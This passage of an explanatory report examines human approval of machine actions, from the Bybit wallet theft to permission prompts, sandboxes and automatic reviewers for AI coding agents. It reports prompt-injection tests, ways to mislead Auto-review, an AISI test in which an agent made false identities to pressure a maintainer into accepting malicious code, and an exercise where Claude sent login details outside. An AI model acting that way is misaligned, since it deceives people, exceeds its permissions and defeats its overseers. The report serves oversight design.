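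### Readable details and independent checks

The most direct remedy is a signing device that explains the transaction in plain language. For Bybit, it could have displayed "Replace this wallet's rules with an unknown program". Qin and Duan tested a similar idea with 128 people. Those who saw plain-language explanations identified risky requests more accurately and found the task less demanding than those who used an ordinary wallet display.

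The signing device must decode the transaction itself, like an approval device for spacecraft commands. It must also identify the programs involved, and sometimes it won't be able to. Rivas and colleagues suggested that Bybit could have used a simpler wallet that allowed only the few kinds of transfer it needed. A device could describe all of those clearly, so signers would have reason to refuse any request they couldn't read. Even then, signers who approve the same kind of transfer every week may stop reading the descriptions.

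Software can do the comparison more consistently. CertiK recommends using a second device to calculate a short code from the transaction. The signer then compares this code with the one on the hardware wallet. The codes will differ if even one digit of the transaction has changed. This would have exposed the Bybit fraud if the second device had calculated its code from the intended transfer. If it had used the altered transaction, the codes would have matched, and the signer would have had to notice the wrong details.

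Simulating a transaction has the same weakness. The signers at Radiant ran simulations and found nothing wrong, presumably because they tested the legitimate transaction shown on the screen instead of the malicious one sent to the device.

A company can also have its own service check every transaction against a list of permitted destinations and operations. To stop the Bybit theft, such a service would have needed its own key, and the wallet would have had to require its signature as well as the executives'. The hackers submitted the transaction to Ethereum themselves, so the service could not have stopped it by blocking transactions leaving the company.

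*Intent-Bound Authorization for Cryptocurrency Withdrawals Under Backend Compromise* (2026) proposes a similar design, in which independent signers decode the exact transaction data and work out its effects before approving it. The paper compares this with European payment rules, under which an authentication code must become invalid if the amount or payee changes. Bybit's signatures were already tied to the exact transaction in this way, but that did not help because the executives had signed the altered transaction, and their signatures were valid for it.

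### Delays, spending limits and special procedures

A wallet can also hold a signed transaction for a day before carrying it out, giving staff time to cancel it. At Bybit, a delay would have helped only if someone had examined the waiting transaction using a source other than Safe's website. Bybit's finance chief telephoned Zhou about the theft 30 minutes after Zhou signed, but Bybit had discovered it because the money was gone. During a delay, the money would still have been there.

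Delays also make it harder to pay customers quickly. After the theft, Bybit met a surge of withdrawals within 12 hours, partly by borrowing from other firms. An exchange that has to wait a day to draw on its reserve could keep more money in its everyday wallets, but those are easier to rob.

A spending limit based only on the amount would have failed, because the transaction that handed over the wallet moved no ether. When the hackers replaced the wallet's program, they also replaced any limits written in it. A limit works better outside the wallet's replaceable rules, or if the company divides its reserve among several wallets with different signers and approval systems. If all the wallets depend on the same website, hackers can still attack them one after another.

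Banning delegatecalls would have stopped this attack. Companies occasionally need powerful operations, for example to repair a fault in the wallet's program, so *Intent-Bound Authorization for Cryptocurrency Withdrawals Under Backend Compromise* reserves them for a separate procedure. That procedure should run on different software from everyday transfers and ideally include a long delay, since a repair can usually wait longer than a customer's withdrawal. A ban would also have required Bybit to change how it moved tokens, because it had used a delegatecall to move them in January.

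### What Safe and Bybit changed

Safe rebuilt its systems and replaced all its login credentials. It also added a check that rejects a proposed transaction whose signature does not match its details, and Rivas and colleagues confirmed that the check works. The February script depended on such a mismatch, so it would now fail. But hackers who control the website could still submit the altered transaction with its matching signature and change only what the page displays.

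On 26 February, Safe also began publishing signed records of how it produces each software release. These make unauthorised changes easier to detect if someone compares the live website with the record. In *(Not So) Safe{Wallet}*, the security researcher adnanthekhan (2025) found remaining gaps in the release process, though an attacker would need a developer's login details to exploit them. This requirement is not reassuring, because the February attack started with a developer's account.

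Bybit announced that it had completed nine security audits within a month and adopted more than 50 new measures. According to Bybit's *The Billion-Dollar Heist and What It Means for Crypto Security* (2025), security experts now supervise the whole approval procedure. The company also strengthened its protection of signing keys with secure hardware and a method that splits the signing calculation among several parties.

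The expert supervision addresses the fault more directly than the key protection does, because the hackers never stole a key. It will help only if the experts can read the data going to the devices. Bybit's press release gives no results showing whether approvers now catch altered transactions. The company could test this by occasionally sending approvers a harmless altered transaction and counting how many refuse it.

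### Approving a machine's action

Someone who approves a valve command or a thruster firing relies, as Zhou did, on one program to describe the action and another to carry it out. If an attacker can change the command without changing the description, the approval offers no protection. The separate approval device proposed for spacecraft commands is meant to prevent this. But Bybit's executives already had separate devices, so the device must also describe the command in terms the approver can understand, and the approval routine must include someone reading that description.

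Cryptocurrency payments are harder to undo than many machine actions. By August 2026, Bybit had recovered about $48.4 million and another $30.5 million was frozen, together about 5% of the loss (Bybit, 2026). The Ukrainian power companies, by contrast, closed their breakers again within hours. Long delays and multiple approvals make the most sense for actions that cannot be reversed, although an aircraft or spacecraft may not have time for them.

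George thought the hackers had probably spent many months on the Bybit theft. Few machine commands would earn an attacker $1.5 billion, so most operators are less likely to face thieves this well prepared. But the attackers in Ukraine prepared for nine months with no apparent prospect of payment, so a system with no money in it can still attract attackers willing to spend months preparing.

Independent checks are also easier for a payment than for a physical action. A program can usually calculate what an Ethereum transaction will do before anyone signs it. A program checking a command to open a valve can confirm which valve will open, but it needs accurate tank readings to predict whether opening the valve is safe.

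## AI agents that ask a person for permission

An AI agent that writes and runs software on a programmer's computer stops to ask her before doing anything that its settings don't already allow. She may have to approve hundreds of small actions in a day, whereas Bybit's executives had a single transaction to check. Usually her console works and nobody is trying to trick her, so the main danger is that she stops reading the requests after the first few dozen and then approves a harmful one.

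### What the agent asks and what the person sees

Suppose a person asks an agent to fix a fault in their company's website. A language model, the part of the agent that decides what to do, reads some files and proposes an action, such as changing a file or running a command. Before the agent carries out the action, another part of it checks the action against a list of rules. If the rules allow the action, it goes ahead. If they don't, the agent displays the action and waits for the person's answer. The model then receives the result, or the person's refusal, and proposes the next action.

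An agent's permission rules determine how often a person has to answer. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes a cautious set for the company's coding agent, Claude Code, which could run a few harmless commands without asking but needed approval for file changes and most other operations. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works in a sandbox, a restricted environment that stops it from changing files outside a chosen folder or using the internet. According to OpenAI's documentation, Codex asks for approval when it needs to go beyond these limits.

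A person needs some expertise to judge a command that an agent asks to run. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* argues that programmers can usually read these commands, but that nobody should expect an office worker to judge one that finds and deletes every temporary file in a folder.

Even a programmer sees the command rather than its effects. If the agent asks to run a file called "cleanup.py", she can't tell from the name what the file will delete. The prompt may also misstate what she is approving, much as Safe's website misled Bybit's signers. Security researchers reported this problem in several coding tools in July 2026.

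### What a high approval rate means

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that Claude Code users approved 93% of permission requests, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a figure of 97%. Anthropic interprets the 97% figure as a sign that many people approve requests without reading them, though it accepts that most of the requests were probably safe.

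A high approval rate alone is weak evidence that a reviewer is careless. If 500 requests include five harmful ones, a perfect reviewer approves 495, or 99%. A reviewer who catches half of the harmful ones approves 99.5% on average, and one who approves everything without looking reaches 100%. Nobody can tell these reviewers apart without knowing how many requests should have been refused.

Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. People are willing to refuse, but a plan is easier to disagree with than a command. A user may reject a safe plan because she prefers a different approach.

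Approval rates also leave out the actions that nobody reviewed. In June 2026, about half of the people using Claude Code from the command line had written rules that let some commands run without asking. Some rules allowed any command, and many more allowed any code in a particular programming language, which is nearly as permissive in practice. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the approval prompts turned off. This can be reasonable when the agent is running on an isolated computer where it can do little damage.

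### Whether people notice a dangerous request

To measure how well people review permission requests, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not for what, and approving the command did not run it. 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% among people who had already answered at least 50 requests.

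The testers worked in a test environment and had nothing of their own to lose. Some may have assumed that a study would not let them do any damage, and a programmer protecting her company's customer records would probably check more carefully. Fatigue may not explain all of the drop, since the testers who had answered 50 requests may have included those who clicked fastest from the start. Anthropic published the study to support a change to its product, so an independent repeat would be valuable. But an error rate this high is hard to dismiss, and trials of doctors checking AI advice also found that people miss planted errors.

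Anthropic gave the same commands to auto mode, its automatic reviewer, which blocked 937 of them (89%), including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers refused only six of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, or about 5%, so adding their review to auto mode would have stopped almost no further commands.

The company's data from real use is harder to interpret. Among sessions that its safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users were not randomly assigned to a mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. In addition, an AI model graded the harm, and the figures exclude sessions that the safety system did not flag.

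### Fewer requests and more time for each

The number of requests an agent makes affects how much harm gets through. Suppose an agent asks its user for permission 500 times a day, five of the requests are harmful, and she spends 20 seconds on each request. Reviewing them all takes her 10,000 seconds, or nearly three hours. If she catches half of the harmful requests, she approves 2.5 of them a day on average.

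Now suppose a filter approves 450 of the requests and sends her the other 50, which include 4.5 of the harmful ones on average. She can spend 200 seconds on each in the same total time. If she now catches 80% of the harmful requests she sees, she misses 0.9 of them on average. The filter lets through another 0.5, so 1.4 pass in total.

| Arrangement | Requests she sees | Seconds on each | Share of harmful requests she catches | Harmful requests that pass |
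|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 500 | 20 | 50% | 2.5 |
| Filter, and the extra time helps | 50 | 200 | 80% | 1.4 |
| Filter, but the extra time doesn't help | 50 | 200 | 50% | 2.75 |

A filter this good may be feasible. In tests by Anthropic, the fast first stage of auto mode flagged 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. At those rates, it would send her about 47 of the 500 requests, including, on average, 4.7 of the five harmful ones.

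It is less certain that she would use the extra time well. If she still caught only half of the harmful requests she saw, slightly more would pass than without the filter, because its misses would be added to hers. The filter reduces the harm only if she catches at least 56% of the harmful requests she sees. But if she spent only 20 seconds on each of the 50 requests, she would finish in 17 minutes. Many companies would accept one extra harmful request every four days, on average, to save two and a half hours of her time each day.

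The example also assumes that all harmful requests are equally serious and equally easy to spot. The ones that fool the filter may be the ones that would fool her too, and an attacker could design requests to get past the filter. However, harmful requests would make up 9% of what she sees instead of 1%, which gives her more reason to keep looking.

A sandbox lets an agent act without asking where it can do little damage, which reduces the number of permission prompts without predicting which requests are harmful. Anthropic found that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84% in its own use.

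### Software that answers the requests

Anthropic and OpenAI have gone further than the filter in the example by letting software answer most permission requests. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans, and in October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps.

When the first stage of Claude Code's auto mode flags an action, a second stage reasons about whether to block it. This stage receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to approve an action. If it blocks the action, the agent looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the person for permission.

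The second stage reduces the share of harmless actions that auto mode blocks from 8.5% to 0.4%, but it also lets through more of the dangerous ones. Of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond its instructions, the whole system missed 17%. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 10% to 30%.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the software detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up old branches" may want it to delete old versions of the code from her own computer but not from the server she shares with colleagues. The software has to infer that limit because her request doesn't state it.

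OpenAI's equivalent for Codex is Auto-review. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates its effect with 10,000 actions. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 would have interrupted the user. Of those 720, Auto-review approved 713 and refused seven. The agent found a safer alternative for four of the seven and stopped to ask the user about the other three.

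A person can consider three questions much more carefully than 720, but these figures don't show how many of the 713 approved actions were harmful. In a separate test with artificial cases, Auto-review refused about 90% of the actions in which the agent had overstepped. Trębacz and colleagues also found ways to mislead Auto-review, and they warn that it does not protect against a model that deliberately hides its intentions. Such a model could make a request look harmless or do its damage inside the sandbox.

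An automatic reviewer helps some agents more than others. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that the agent reads. With Codex, attacks succeeded about 19% of the time when the agent had full access and about 6% with Auto-review. With Anthropic's latest models, 0.09% of attacks succeeded without auto mode and none with it, so the models' own resistance mattered far more than the reviewer in this test.

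### The maintainer who refused an agent's code

An agent may also seek approval from someone who doesn't know it is an agent. In August 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced AI models, reported that an agent had created false online identities and used them to pressure a software maintainer to accept malicious code. The maintainer, who decides which changes go into the project, refused.

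The agent had been working on a cyber security exercise, which AISI ran 122 times with several models. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol took two. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* notes that neither model is commercially available in the configuration AISI used. The testers had deliberately given the agents internet access and turned off some safeguards, so the results don't show how often an ordinary user's agent would do this.

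SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* reports that the maintainer also had help from a student in Texas, who had warned the maintainer about the code. The student began to doubt his conclusion during the exchange, but he then checked the agent's claims independently by running the code in an isolated environment, and confirmed that it was malicious.

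Tony Garcia, the security chief of the technology company Infineo, argues in TechTarget's *The human in the loop is falling asleep* that overloaded reviewers may be a greater risk to most organisations than agents that manipulate reviewers. His team's agents can produce dozens of code changes a day that each need a person's approval, and he expects people to end up approving them in bulk. Garcia is describing one company, but Anthropic's testers missed most of the dangerous commands even though nobody pressed them to approve.

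### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act will require companies that make high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate, overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. The companies must also help overseers stay aware of automation bias.

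A permission prompt meets only part of Article 14's requirements. It lets a person refuse an action, but it doesn't help her interpret a command she can't read. Knowing about automation bias may not help her much either, since training about it only partly protected the students in the gauge-and-map experiment. Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors that an overseer must catch. A company might therefore claim that adding a prompt hardly anyone reads is enough to comply, although a regulator could reply that such oversight isn't effective.

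Whether the article covers an agent depends mainly on what the agent is used for. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes recruitment, as well as safety functions in electricity supply. These rules might therefore apply to an agent that helps keep a power network safe, but would not normally apply to one that repairs a shop's website.

The requirements do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for the listed uses, but an amending law postponed them. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

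Companies that want to prepare can use the EDPS's 2026 checklist on human intervention, although for them it is only advice.

### When to ask a person and when to limit the agent

The best argument for human approval is that the person knows things the software doesn't. A sandbox can block an agent from a customer database, but it can't determine whether the user wanted those records deleted. The user may also know that a colleague is about to show the website to a client, so even a harmless update should wait. The law also sometimes requires a person to take responsibility, as when an auditor must personally sign off an audit.

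Limits on an agent's access don't depend on anyone's attention. A sandbox blocks the five-hundredth forbidden action as reliably as the first, and it still works when the user has been deceived. In an exercise at Anthropic in February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a malicious task. Anthropic repeated the task 25 times, and Claude sent login details to an outside address in 24 of those runs. An automatic reviewer that checks actions against the user's instructions had no grounds to block them, because the instructions came from the user. Anthropic concluded that only limits on the agent's access to files and the network would have prevented the theft.

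An agent needs some access to be useful, and attackers can exploit whatever access it has. An outside researcher found that a malicious file could lead Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, to send a user's files to an attacker's account on Anthropic's service. Cowork's sandbox worked as designed, but it allowed connections to that service because the product couldn't run without them. Anthropic has since restricted these connections. Sandboxes can also hide an agent's activity from a company's security software.

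Another approach is to let the agent act without approval and have a person step in when it goes wrong, which is called having a human "on the loop" rather than "in the loop". Anthropic found that experienced users of Claude Code approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but also interrupt the agent more often. Interrupting works when a long task drifts off course, but it is too slow to stop a command that deletes a database in a second. It also requires sustained watching, which Bainbridge thought people do badly.

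How easily someone can undo an action is therefore a good guide to whether the agent should ask first. Programmers keep earlier versions of their code, so they can reverse a bad edit in seconds, and auto mode lets agents change files within a project without any review. Nobody can take back a confidential file once an outsider has copied it. Garcia makes the same distinction: "what can be unwound versus what can't". Some actions can only be partly undone. An agent that enters the wrong price on a website can correct it an hour later, but the company may still have to honour orders placed in the meantime.

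A company that requires approval only for the few actions it can't reverse can make each request much more informative. For example, it could replace a line of code with "Delete 4,312 customer records from the live database. The last backup is nine days old." The software should get those figures from the database and the backup system, because an agent that has misunderstood its task may also describe it wrongly. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.
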